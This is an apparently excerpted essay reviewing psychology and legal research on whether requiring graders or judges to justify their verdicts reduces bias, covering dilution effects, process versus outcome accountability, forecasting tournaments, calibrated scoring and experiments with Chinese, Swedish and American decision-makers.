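With no extra features, the grader's overall judgment would be −4. If the weight on the extra features, *w*, is 0.25, the judgment is −3. If having to give reasons makes the grader attend more to everything on the page and *w* rises to 0.75, the judgment is −2, even though the grader has found the error and still considers it just as serious.

This can reverse the grader's preference. Suppose a rival answer has only one feature, a less serious error that scores −2.5. The grader prefers the rival at *w* = 0.25, but prefers the padded answer at *w* = 0.75, even though its error is worse. Graders who added scores instead of averaging them would avoid this problem, because zeros don't change a sum.

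Most presentation cues are attractive, however, not neutral. If each of the four features scores +2, the impression becomes (−12 + 8*w*)/(3 + 4*w*).

| Weight of each extra feature (*w*) | Neutral features | Attractive features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3 | −2.5 |
| 0.75 | −2 | −1 |
| 1.5 | −1.33 | 0 |

Attractive features can make the impression favorable once *w* exceeds 1.5, whereas neutral ones can only pull it toward zero. Attractive features also bias a grader who adds up feature values, since each one raises the total.

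Tetlock and Boettger did not test attractive irrelevant features, but Peters and Rothbart come closer in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They argue from two experiments that irrelevant details change a judgment by changing how well a person seems to fit a category. In their view, the original studies found dilution because the added details made the person seem less typical of the category, and more typical details can remove the effect or reverse it. By the same logic, a list of references might make a weak answer seem more like good work, because good work often has one.

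The averaging model is not an established account of what people do. To reproduce Tetlock and Boettger's results, the model would have to give the irrelevant facts a combined weight 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the relevant ones for participants who expected no interview, and more than 4.6 times for those who expected one. It is hard to believe that anyone thinks tennis and cheerfulness matter that much more than hours of study. Some participants may have lost confidence in the prediction and given the average. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, also found dilution in five experiments, but attributed it to how people judge missing evidence rather than to errors in combining relevant and irrelevant evidence.

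### Choosing what is easy to defend

Having to give reasons can also change which option people choose, because some options are easier to defend than others. In the main experiment of Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), 372 students chose among beers, cars and other goods. One beer cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and another cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. For some students, Simonson added a third beer that cost $3.10 and was no better than the $2.80 one. Nobody has a reason to buy the third beer, but its presence gives people a reason to choose the $2.80 beer, which is plainly a better buy than the $3.10 one. For other students, the third beer cost $2.20 and was no better than the $1.90 one, which made the $1.90 beer look good instead. An option's gain from the presence of a clearly worse one is called the *attraction effect*.

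Some students expected their choices to remain confidential. The rest expected their choices to be shown to the class in a booklet, under their names, and knew they might have to justify them. In the first group, 67% chose the $2.80 beer when the third beer favored it and 57% when the third beer favored its rival. In the second group, the figures were 87% and 53%. The third beer, which hardly anyone should want, therefore shifted choices by 10 percentage points in the first group and 34 in the second. Across the beers and cars, the shift was on average about 17 points larger in the second group.

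According to Simonson, students didn't know whether their classmates cared more about price or quality, but they knew nobody could dispute that a beer was a better choice than one of the same quality that cost more. When 100 other students rated how the class would receive each choice, they expected options that were clearly better than another option to be easier to justify and to attract less criticism.

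Simonson also studied the *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle of the range. The evidence that accountability strengthens this effect is weaker. Accountability strengthened it in a pilot study of 147 students, but in the main experiment the difference averaged only 2.6 points and was not significant. Simonson suggests that the instructions may have been less convincing at two of the three universities. The students who rated the choices expected a middle option to attract less criticism but did not think it easier to justify, and some described people who pick the middle as "wishy washy".

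If graders behave like these students, they may favor answers whose advantages are easy to see and hard to dispute. No reviewer will dispute that one answer has more steps and a summary, but a grader who isn't sure whether its fourth step is valid may avoid basing the verdict on that. The attraction effect itself might also appear when graders rank three or more answers, because a weaker version of a padded answer could make the padded one look better.

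But these students were choosing products to suit their own tastes, and Simonson expected reasons to matter most when people are unsure what they prefer. A grader who has found a false step, such as a division by zero, is in a different position because the error itself is a very defensible reason for the verdict.

### Features that are easy to name

Giving reasons can distort a judgment even when no one will read them. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analyzed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with expert ratings than those who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's.

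Wilson and Schooler explain the two exercises differently. Analyzing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which people then use. Evaluating many attributes can make the options seem more alike, an effect similar to dilution. Grading forms with a comment box for each criterion may have the same problem. Prompts that list criteria have made some model judges more biased.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) explain in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* that people often don't know why they like something. When asked for reasons, they give ones that come to mind easily and sound plausible, and may then adopt whatever opinion those reasons imply. For example, someone who enjoys a Monet may find it easiest to mention that a haystack is a dull subject, and end up liking the painting less.

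Wilson and his coauthors showed five posters to 43 women. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous pictures, including two captioned photographs of cats. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each then chose a poster to take home. Of the 21 women who had written about their plans, 20 chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had written reasons. About three and a half weeks later, the women who had written reasons were less satisfied with their choices than the others.

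The women who wrote reasons knew they would not have to hand them in, and the experimenter put the pages in a trash can. They also chose their posters unobserved, so worry about defending the choice to a reader can't easily explain the result. Wilson and his coauthors acknowledge a criticism of the jam and course studies, that people aren't wrong just because they disagree with experts about jam. The later phone calls address this criticism because regretting one's own choice is better evidence of a mistake, though still only about a matter of taste.

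### "Clear, detailed, well organized"

Graders often justify a high mark by saying that the writing is clear. This can be a good reason, since an assignment may ask for clear writing. When the mark is supposed to reflect correctness, however, clear writing is not evidence that the answer is correct.

Simple dilution doesn't explain such a comment well. Neutral features move a mark toward the middle, so they can raise a bad answer's very low mark, but not to a high one. To give a high mark because of these features, the grader must count them as merits. This most resembles the condition in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment with extra supporting facts, where accountable people made the strongest predictions. A grader who hasn't found the error may treat tidiness and detail as further evidence of a good answer, and having to justify the mark may lead the grader to give that evidence more weight.

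Graders who must give reasons may rely more on presentation because it is easy to name. Almost anyone can call an answer detailed without having followed it, whereas explaining why a proof works requires understanding it. If a reviewer will read the comment, graders may also favor reasons that are easy to defend, since "well organized" is hard to refute. The comment alone can't show which explanation is right, or whether the grader wrote it to justify a mark given for other reasons. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having some graders write reasons and throw them away unread. If writing reasons raises the marks for padded answers even in this group, ease of naming is enough to explain the bias. If it raises them only when a reviewer will read the reasons, ease of defense is more likely.

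### Whether checking an answer is different

Jam and posters are matters of taste, while questions of correctness often have a definite answer that a grader can reach by explicit steps. There is therefore a good case that the studies of taste are weak evidence about grading. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons worsened judgments on a task they classed as "intuitive" but improved them on one they classed as "analytic".

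Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) propose an explanation that fits this pattern in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*: people give more weight to whatever they put into words. Giving reasons should therefore help when the important features are easy to find and describe, and hurt when they are not. Sieck and his coauthors cite a 1962 experiment in which people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, better when they had to give a reason for each move. A grader comparing 3.8 with 3.11 should benefit in the same way, because stating the reason also checks the answer.

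Their own experiments show that a task can require reasoning and still be hard to put into words. Participants read pairs of stories and rated how soundly they matched from 1 to 5. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses, the hawk gives him feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A true analogy has the same plot with different characters. For example, a country survives a neighbor's badly aimed missiles and offers to sell the neighbor computers, and the neighbor promises peace. A look-alike also has a bird and a hunter, but the hunter breaks his promise and kills the bird.

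In the second experiment, which had 128 participants, people who rated the pairs straight away gave true analogies an average of 3.8 and look-alikes 3.0. People who first wrote down reasons gave them 3.9 and 3.5, so the gap was half as large. Their reasons dealt mostly with single events that the stories shared, and any mention of the larger plot was usually vague. People who wrote reasons listed an average of 27.0 similarities and 3.5 differences, and they gave higher ratings overall than those who rated straight away. If graders look for merits in the same way, writing reasons could make them more lenient.

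The loss of discrimination was small and, in the first experiment (72 participants), not statistically significant. But the result casts doubt on the assumption that giving reasons helps whenever a task involves logic. A long proof has an overall structure too, and a grader may find it easier to praise a familiar technique than to explain why the argument as a whole fails.

The effect of giving reasons therefore depends a lot on what the grader knows. Wilson and his coauthors describe an earlier study in which analyzing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot. *The effect of introspection on judgment and decision making* (2016) reports that when people explained their visual choices, the effect on performance depended on the quality of their explanations. A mathematician grading a proof may find plenty of relevant features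 to mention, while a grader who can't follow it may have only the headings and the confident tone to write about. Asking for reasons could then make the mathematician's mark more accurate and the other grader's less accurate.

Analytical tasks are not necessarily safe from dilution. Tetlock and Boettger note that it also occurs in experiments with marbles and urns, where the right answer can be calculated. Finding and naming an error may not prevent dilution, since a grader can write that step four is wrong and still mark less harshly because of four tidy features.

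## Answering for the method or for the result

Whether graders answer for their method or their result affects which mistakes a reviewer can catch. A grader might find the false step in a proof but mark it leniently because the layout is tidy. She can still describe her checking accurately, and a reviewer who reads her description will see competent work. The reviewer could catch the mistake only by comparing her mark with the one the proof deserved.

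Suppose a grader passes a computer program. Under process accountability, she might have to tell a reviewer which inputs she tried, what the program returned and why she stopped testing. If those steps were sensible, she has done her job even if the program later crashes. Under outcome accountability, someone runs the program through a full set of tests and scores her on whether "pass" was the right verdict, so a lucky guess earns as much credit as a careful check. The handbook chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* describes most real systems as changing mixtures of the two.

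### An early result in favor of method

In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) reported two experiments in which people estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes. Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, cites their work as early evidence that people judge more accurately when they answer for their method rather than their results.

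The advantage over people who had to answer for neither the method nor the result was narrower. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), answering for the method did not raise overall accuracy in either experiment, but it improved calibration in the first and discrimination in the second. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true. A grader who puts a 70% chance of being correct on every answer, in a batch where 70% are correct, is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate between correct and incorrect answers.

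Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found that people who answered for their method used irrelevant information more often, which fits the dilution experiments. They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a batter, because it adds pressure without guidance. They suspected that stress explained the damage. But Sluga knows of only one study that has measured stress under both kinds of accountability, and it found similar levels.

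### When features add up and when they interact

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) argued in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task, though many researchers at the time regarded it as simply better. They distinguished two ways of judging. A person can work out what each feature contributes and add up the contributions, as a teacher does when giving separate credit for reasoning and style. Or a person can compare the new case with similar cases in memory, as a tutor does when asking which of the professor's sample essays this one most resembles.

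*Contingencies*, De Langhe's dissertation, includes the article and describes the experiments in detail. In the first, 131 students predicted the popularity of simple mobile phones on a scale from 0 to 8. The phones differed in color, shape and number of buttons, and the students learned the right figure after each of 120 predictions. Some students expected to be interviewed about their strategy and evaluated only on how well they justified it, while others expected to be evaluated only on accuracy. All agreed to let other participants and instructors see their scores.

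For half the students, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity, while for the rest, a feature's effect depended on the phone's other features. The table shows four of the eight phones, without the random noise the experimenters added.

| Features present | Popularity when features add up | Popularity when features interact |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 7 | 1 |
| A only | 4 | 7 |
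| C only | 2 | 4.3 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

When features added up, students who answered for their strategy made smaller errors, by about 0.2 points in the regression, against an average error of 1.37. When features interacted, the average error was 2.35 and the kind of accountability made no detectable difference, even though students who answered for their strategy reported working more systematically on both tasks.

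A second experiment with 87 students gave the same pattern. On the additive task, the average error was 2.46 for students answering for their strategy and 2.73 for those answering for accuracy, and the students who benefited were those who scored low on a test of analytical reasoning. In a third experiment, with 86 students and only an additive task, the average errors were 1.38 and 1.71 respectively. De Langhe also fitted each student's predictions to models of the two ways of judging. Among students less inclined to analytical thinking, those who answered for their strategy relied more on adding up features. There was no sign that accountability changed anyone's use of remembered cases.

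Sluga repeated the additive experiment and found effects about half as large, with much weaker statistical evidence. A more basic limitation is that none of de Langhe's experiments included students who were accountable for neither process nor outcome, so it is unclear whether process accountability helped or outcome accountability did harm.

Hoffmann and her coauthors included such a group. Their participants looked at drawings of bugs and estimated how poisonous each bug was, from 0 to 50 milligrams per liter, using the length of its legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots. They made 250 estimates with feedback and then judged 15 new bugs without it. After 20 randomly chosen estimates of the 250, people in the justification group had to explain their reasoning in writing, well enough for someone else looking at the bug to reach the same estimate. The closer that person came, the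 better the writer's chance of winning a €50 voucher.

In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features interacted, and Hoffmann and colleagues expected justification to do harm by pulling people away from remembered cases. In the second, with 110 people, the features added up, and they expected justification to help. They found neither effect. The average error on the new bugs was 6.2 with justification and 5.5 without it in the first experiment, and 6.2 and 5.8 in the second. The second experiment's results favored no improvement over an improvement by about eleven to one. Justification also did not change how people judged, and only made them slightly less confident just after writing an explanation.

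People who gave more informative explanations were not more accurate, which is a concern for anyone who plans to read graders' explanations. The correlation between explanation quality and success at the task was close to zero in the first experiment and −0.16 in the second. Many explanations mentioned only superficial features of the bug.

This was a mild form of accountability, with an unknown reader and few explanations. Everyone also earned money for accuracy, so even the comparison group was answering for results to some extent. Still, Hoffmann and her coauthors suggest a plausible reading of the whole set of experiments, in which answering for results makes people worse at additive tasks and answering for method has little effect.

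Grading includes both kinds of task. A rubric that gives up to five points each for evidence, structure and style adds features up, but one false step can invalidate a proof however good the other steps are. Process accountability may still help with proofs, because a grader who knows the mathematics can check each step against known rules, whereas the students with the phones had to discover a hidden pattern by trial and error.

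### A forecasting tournament

The strongest evidence for outcome accountability comes from a much longer study. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,850 people through ten months of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. Forecasters gave probabilities, wrote justifications and could update both until each question closed.

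The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their method or an equal mix of the two. All had the same training in good forecasting practice. Half of the method score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often forecasters updated their forecasts, how many links they included in their justifications and how many longer comments they wrote. For the other half, other trained forecasters rated how useful each justification was and how well it applied the training. Those being scored knew roughly how the scoring worked but not which habits counted.

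The table gives accuracy as a *Brier score*, the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that occurs scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. Each score is for a group's average forecast. The last column shows how often reading a justification led another forecaster to change a prediction.

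| Forecasters answered for | Brier score | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The people who answered for their method wrote the most persuasive justifications and made the least accurate forecasts. When readers changed a forecast after reading a justification, the forecast became more accurate 85% of the time across the three groups. But changes prompted by the method group's justifications improved accuracy no more than changes prompted by the other groups'.

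The difference between the two groups was smaller for individual forecasters than for the group averages. Forecasters answering for method and those answering for accuracy did about equally well on early questions, but a gap opened on later ones. Chang and colleagues attribute this to learning. People who answer only for accuracy can drop a method that isn't working, while those who answer for following good practice have a reason to keep it. Both groups learned the outcomes, so the difference lay in what the scoring rewarded.

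Chang and his coauthors admit that a defender of process accountability can always say they tested a poor version of it. Their method score did reward activity and good writing along with good thinking. But they had three years of data on which habits went with accuracy, and few organizations that employ graders know as much about good grading. A more serious limit is that graders often lack the steady feedback the forecasters had. A grader who never finds out which of her verdicts were wrong can't learn from her mistakes, however much her pay depends on being right.

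### Gaming the score and staging the rigor

Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, describe how each kind of accountability goes wrong. People who answer for results can manipulate them. When managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, they shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, at a cost to the company. Analysts could similarly raise their accuracy scores by making more easy predictions or by having near misses counted as hits. They might also stay close to the consensus, because an agency can't fire everyone for making the same mistake.

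A grader can do the same in simple ways. If 90% of the answers in a batch are correct, she can pass all of them unread and be right 90% of the time. If she can choose which answers to grade, she can leave the long proofs to someone else.

Outcome scores also reward luck. Suppose one grader is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and each is scored on ten verdicts. The weaker grader will score higher about 22% of the time and tie about 18% of the time. With a hundred verdicts each, the weaker grader will score higher only about 4% of the time. If a company checks ten verdicts a month and pays bonuses on the result, those bonuses will depend partly on luck.

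Process accountability protects people from bad luck, but Tetlock and Mellers warn that it can become a ritual. They describe "Potemkin-village facades" of rigor that keep outside critics quiet, and analysts who put their effort into convincing superiors of their rigor. Outcome scores can also protect a dissenter whose colleagues call her methods deficient, if she turns out to be right. Tetlock and Mellers observe that people tend to prefer the system that suits their level of trust. For example, critics who distrust schools want test results and doubt any account of how well the teaching is going.

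Requiring an explanation regulates the grader's method, and she can meet the requirement with text that only looks thorough. She can restate the question, go through the answer paragraph by paragraph and mention every criterion without checking the one step that matters. The reviewer then has to grade her explanation, and may also be swayed by how polished it is.

Process rules are harder to satisfy this way when they demand something that only a real check produces. A grader asked to explain why a program is correct may just write an essay. If asked instead for an input they tried and the output they got, they may still choose a weak test, but a reviewer can repeat it in seconds and find out whether it happened. Tetlock and Mellers describe a mixed arrangement in finance that would also suit grading. Traders can earn a lot by being right, but only within the firm's risk limits, and they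 can lose their jobs for exceeding those limits even when they make money. A grading scheme could likewise give no credit for a verdict without a repeatable check, and score the rest on accuracy.

### Scoring graders before anyone knows the answer

Outcome accountability can work even when nobody has the right answer at the time of grading, which is generally when graders are needed. In the forecasting tournament, nobody knew the answers when the forecasts came in. Graders can likewise commit to their verdicts now and receive their scores later, when someone has run the program, a specialist has read the proof or a machine has checked it.

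For this purpose it helps to ask for a probability that the answer is correct, because the Brier score rewards honesty. A grader who believes the chance is *p* and reports *q* can expect a penalty of

2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If she believes 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while rounding up to certainty gives 0.60. A grader who lets polish talk her into 90% pays 1.62 if the answer is wrong.

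The later check has to include answers that graders rejected. Tetlock and Mellers point out that predictions about policies that were never adopted are hard to score, and rejected answers pose the same problem because people rarely go back to test them. If the company investigates only the answers it used, a grader who wrongly rejects plain, correct work will never find out. Checking a random sample of all verdicts avoids this, and it is practical even when each check takes a specialist several hours.

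When it would take too long to find out which verdicts were right, a company can mix in items whose answers it already knows. *The social context of accountability*, an experiment on performance appraisal with 191 raters, used this kind of incentive by telling some raters that their reward would depend on how their ratings compared with true performance scores. In grading, the known items should include polished wrong answers and plain right ones, with enough wrong answers that a grader who passes everything will do badly. The known items must also look like the rest of the batch, or graders will be careful only with those items.

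An organizer can score some verdicts even on questions that nobody can answer yet. They can take a proof of unknown validity, break one step in a copy and polish the copy's presentation. The broken copy is no sounder than the original, whether or not the original is valid, so a grader who judges the copy more correct has made a mistake. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and the comparison means little if the original was already badly flawed.

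Agreement with other graders is an easier standard to apply, but a much worse substitute. It rewards each grader for predicting what the others will say, so if they all like headings, the safest verdict favors headings.

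## Writing reasons before or after the verdict

Some judges report that a ruling they had settled on "won't write". Reasons that had seemed sound look weak once written down, and the judge changes the ruling. A grader can benefit in the same way only if her verdict is still open when she starts to write. If she has already entered it, she is more likely to look for reasons to support it, as people in Tetlock's experiments did once they had given an opinion.

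Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, tested the effect of writing reasons before or after the verdict on Chinese judges attending courses at a judges' college in Zhejiang province. The judges read short cases during class and decided them online.

### The same case in two orders

In one case, a poor man is rushing his wife to the hospital on a motorcycle after her water has broken. He accidentally hits another man, who spends 56 days in the hospital and loses a lot of income. The law requires the driver to pay for the whole loss, but he can't easily afford it, and a sympathetic judge may want to reduce the sum.

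Of the 81 judges who returned a verdict, 37 had to write their reasons before deciding. The other 44 decided first and gave their reasons on the next page. Of the judges who wrote first, 24 (65%) awarded full compensation, compared with 14 (32%) of those who decided first, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = .003). The average award was 183,490 yuan among judges who wrote first and 138,402 yuan among those who decided first.

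The judges who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions (56% compared with 69%). Liu's explanation is that those who wrote afterward used the writing to convince themselves they had been right.

Both groups wrote reasons, so this experiment comes close to isolating the effect of order. But the judges who decided first may not have known that they would have to explain themselves, in which case the experiment compared people who decided with reasons in mind with people who expected to give none. A grader who sees a comment box below the score differs from both groups, because she picks the score before writing reasons but already knows the box is there.

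It is also unclear whether writing first made the judges less biased, because all of them read about the pregnant wife. Those who wrote first may have given her less weight, or they may have been stricter with everyone. Separating the two explanations would require some judges to read the case without the sympathetic facts.

### A bribe that should not affect the sentence

Liu's next set of experiments, with 145 judges, did vary an irrelevant fact. The judges read about a case in which three men rob a woman in her car and flee on a motorcycle. She chases them to recover her money and knocks them down, and one dies. The judges decided whether she had acted in legitimate self-defense, which means acquittal, or used excessive force, and then gave a sentence. Half of them also read that she was a government official, that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day, and that a separate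 trial would deal with the bribery.

This is a cue-swap test, except that different judges saw the two versions. Liu treats the bribe as irrelevant to self-defense. Even if the woman had no right to keep the money she was chasing, that hardly seems to justify a much longer sentence for the death.

Liu also varied the procedure. Some judges decided at once, with no time limit. Others first wrote down reasons that could justify each of the two verdicts. A third group had to wait one minute before opening the decision page and could reread the case while they waited.

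| Procedure | Average sentence in years, no bribe | Average sentence in years, bribe | Convicted, no bribe | Convicted, bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 | 2.04 | 55.6% | 70.8% |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| Wait one minute | 0.65 | 0.98 | 47.6% | 61.9% |

Because the design varies two things, the bribe and the procedure, it can show whether the procedure changes the effect of the bribe. The calculation takes the difference between the two sentences under each procedure and then compares those differences:

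(2.04 − 0.74) − (0.96 − 0.62) = 1.30 − 0.34 = 0.96.

The bribe added 1.30 years when judges decided immediately and 0.34 years when they wrote reasons first. Writing reasons therefore cut the bribe's effect by 0.96 years, or about three quarters, and the pause cut it by 0.97 years.

These reductions are large, but Liu could not measure them precisely because each combination of bribe and procedure had only 20 to 27 judges. The bribe had a significant effect among judges who decided at once (*p* = .002) and no significant effect in the other groups, but, as with Chaiken's students, that does not show that the groups differ. The estimated difference of 0.96 has a standard error of 0.53, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of two years to a very slight increase. Liu calls this result marginally significant, meaning it passes a 10% threshold but not the usual 5%. The result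 for the pause narrowly misses even the 10% threshold.

A study this imprecise could easily miss a real effect. The result would be significant at the 5% level about seven times in ten if writing reasons removed the whole 1.30-year gap, but only about a quarter of the time if it removed half.

The pause brought the sentences closer together but barely changed the gap in conviction rates. The bribe raised convictions by about 15 percentage points among judges who decided at once and by 14 points among those who waited. Among judges who wrote reasons, the gap disappeared. None of these differences is statistically significant, so they don't establish that writing works better than waiting. With groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of more than 50 points in the gap.

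At the end, Liu asked the judges how often their feelings about the litigants affect their decisions. About 73% answered "never" or "only in extreme circumstances". Yet among judges who decided immediately, the average sentence was almost three times as long when the woman had taken a bribe. Asking graders whether polish sways them is probably no more informative.

### A prior record that should affect it

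A procedure that made judges ignore everything about the defendant would also have passed this test. Liu therefore ran what the dissertation calls a placebo test, using a fact that should change the sentence. The same judges read about a waiter who steals 23,172 yuan from his co-workers after going three months without pay. In one version, he has recently served ten months for another theft, which calls for a longer sentence under Chinese law.

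The prior record added 1.05 years when judges decided at once, 1.01 when they wrote reasons first and 0.85 when they waited a minute. Liu concludes that writing and waiting reduce the influence of irrelevant facts but not of relevant ones. We would want a justification requirement to do the same for graders, which in the weighting model means lowering the weight on presentation without changing the weight on substance.

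The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the pattern suggests, partly because the judges did different kinds of writing in the two cases. In the robbery case, they had to give reasons for both verdicts, while in the theft case they only had to explain why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate. The results could also mean that arguing both sides weakens the effect of any emotionally charged fact, relevant or not, while defending one's own sentence changes nothing.

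The estimate for the theft case is also imprecise. Writing reasons changed the effect of the prior record by 0.04 years, with a standard error of 0.50. The data therefore can't rule out that writing removed almost the whole effect or nearly doubled it. They also don't clearly show that writing had different effects in the two cases. The reductions differ by 0.92 years, with a standard error of roughly 0.7 if we treat the two estimates as independent.

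A cleaner test would put both facts in one case and give every writer the same instructions. A similar test for graders would add padding to some answers and a real error to others, then check whether writing reasons reduces the effect of the padding on verdicts but not that of the error.

### Letting someone else write the reasons

Liu later published part of this work as an article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), which replaced the theft case with a study of judges who delegate the writing of reasons, much as some judges have law clerks draft their opinions. Delegation reinforced the bias in that study.

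This matters for grading because a grader can now ask a language model to draft her comments. She might tell it that she prefers the second answer and receive a fluent paragraph explaining why. The reviewer then gets the required reasons, but the grader never has to find out whether she could justify the verdict herself. It is an open question whether delegating to a model has the same effect as delegating to a clerk, but a company that wants reasons to improve verdicts has good reason to check whether its graders write their own.

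Writing one's own reasons does not guarantee an honest account either. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges may use various legal techniques to justify decisions shaped by improper influences.

### Weaker results in Sweden, America and Britain

Other researchers have found smaller effects. For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2018), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues sent Swedish judges a short case in which a witness to an assault had recently served two years for weapons offenses. The judges had to say how much this counted against his credibility. Before answering, some had to write down why the conviction might matter and why it might not.

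Among professional judges, 79% of those who wrote reasons considered the conviction irrelevant, compared with 76% of those who did not. None of the 96 who wrote reasons thought it counted clearly or strongly against him, compared with seven of the 143 who did not write them. The researchers estimate an 87% probability that writing reasons reduced the weight professional judges gave to the conviction, which they call weak evidence. They found no benefit among 372 lay judges, who sit alongside the professionals in Swedish courts. Of the lay judges who wrote reasons, 61% considered the conviction irrelevant, compared with 63% of those who did not.

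Most judges dismissed the conviction anyway, so there was not much bias to remove. The small difference among professionals may also reflect who took part. Fewer judges returned the questionnaire when it asked for reasons, and Zenker and colleagues excluded those who returned it without giving any. The judges who remained may already have been more careful. The study also had no version in which Tony T. had a clean record, and no independent standard for how much a weapons conviction should matter. If giving reasons leads judges to give the conviction less weight, calling that an improvement assumes that the other judges gave it too much.

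Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, had much larger samples, though of ordinary Americans. Each of their three experiments tested a different bias. In the first, 4,679 people considered a highway bill that either their own party or the opposing party supported. In the second, 1,975 people chose between a safe and a risky response to a disease, with the outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths. In the third, 1,171 people considered a crop insurance program that would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs. The bias in the third is failing to support the program more when it would create five times as many jobs.

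Some participants had to "explain in a few sentences" their attitude before choosing. Others had to do a simple cost-benefit calculation, in which they put a value on one unit of the benefit, multiplied that value by the number of units and subtracted the cost. Some did both. The figures in the table are percentage points.

| What varied | Effect on choices with neither procedure | Change when people gave reasons | Change when people calculated |
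|---|---|---|---|
| Which party supports the bill | 29.7 | about 0 | −10.9 |
| Lives saved or deaths | 28.3 | −4.4 | −9.5 |
| 500 or 2,500 jobs | 0.2 | +10.1 | +5.3 |

Giving reasons did not reduce the influence of party. Its effect on the disease problem was small and not statistically significant. It made people respond more to the number of jobs, though that result fell just short of the 5% significance threshold.

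Chen and Libgober suggest that the biases respond differently because more thinking doesn't help people who already want a particular conclusion. Someone who wants to support her party's bill can always find a vague but plausible reason. The calculation turns her attention to quantities instead. It reduced the influence of party even when people got the arithmetic wrong, so the improvement may come simply from having to think about costs and benefits.

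A grader inclined to trust a confident answer may be in much the same position as the loyal party member. She can easily write a few sentences in the answer's favor, and the instruction "explain your rating" requires nothing more. But these participants were choosing policies, where there was no error to find, so the comparison is weaker when a grader can check the answer.

Two earlier studies that Chen and Libgober cite suggest that the effect of asking for a justification depends heavily on how the request is worded and who is writing. In one, party labels had much less influence on people who had to justify their judgment and had also been urged to be even-handed. In the other, asking politicians for justifications made their motivated reasoning worse, perhaps because experienced politicians are good at finding reasons to set inconvenient facts aside, an ability that skilled graders may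 share.

Two further results are discouraging. *Does reason giving affect political attitudes* reports a survey experiment in which some people gave reasons before stating their opinions on six issues in British politics. Writing reasons had very limited effects on how consistent, stable or polarized their opinions were. Wistrich and Rachlinski (2017), in *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, mention their own experiment, in which written explanations did not protect judges from *anchoring*, the tendency to shift a judgment toward a number one has seen. They still recommend that judges state their reasons before announcing a ruling, because this may encourage deliberation.

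Even when giving reasons changes decisions, it does not always reduce bias. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) note that earlier research on judges dealt with their vulnerability to biases. Their own four preregistered experiments tested whether giving reasons affects people's willingness to depart from a legal rule when following it would be unfair. Liu's motorcycle case poses the same conflict. A judge who shows mercy to the driver may be biased by sympathy or may have a defensible view of justice. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, a later comparison of people and language models, Katz and Zamir (2026) found that requiring reasons had little effect on the models' decisions, "in contrast to humans".

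Graders face a similar conflict when a rubric gives marks for structure and an answer is well structured but wrong. If writing reasons makes them follow the rubric more closely, they may mark that answer higher, and the rubric will be at fault.

### Writing, waiting or expecting a reader

If writing reasons first helps, it could work by making graders put their arguments into words, slowing them down, or making them think about who will read the result. A company would want to know which, because if slowing graders down is enough, a timer would cost much less than written explanations.

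Liu favors a version of the second explanation, that writing works by making judges deliberate. The pause reduced the gap in sentences as much as writing did, and judges who wrote or waited were less confident (64% and 66%) than those who decided at once (72%). In the theft case, where judges' first reaction to the prior record agreed with the law, neither procedure lowered confidence. Liu takes this as a sign that deliberation made judges in the robbery case doubt a mistaken first impression.

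But it is hard to see why a one-minute pause should matter so much. Judges who decided at once already spent an average of 206 seconds on the robbery case, compared with 284 for those with the enforced pause and 322 for those who wrote reasons. Perhaps the interruption sent judges back to the facts at the right moment, or perhaps the result is partly luck. Even if writing and waiting produced equal reductions, they could work in different ways. A pause also seems less promising for grading a long proof, because a minute may be enough to set aside one's dislike of a corrupt official but not to find a false step.

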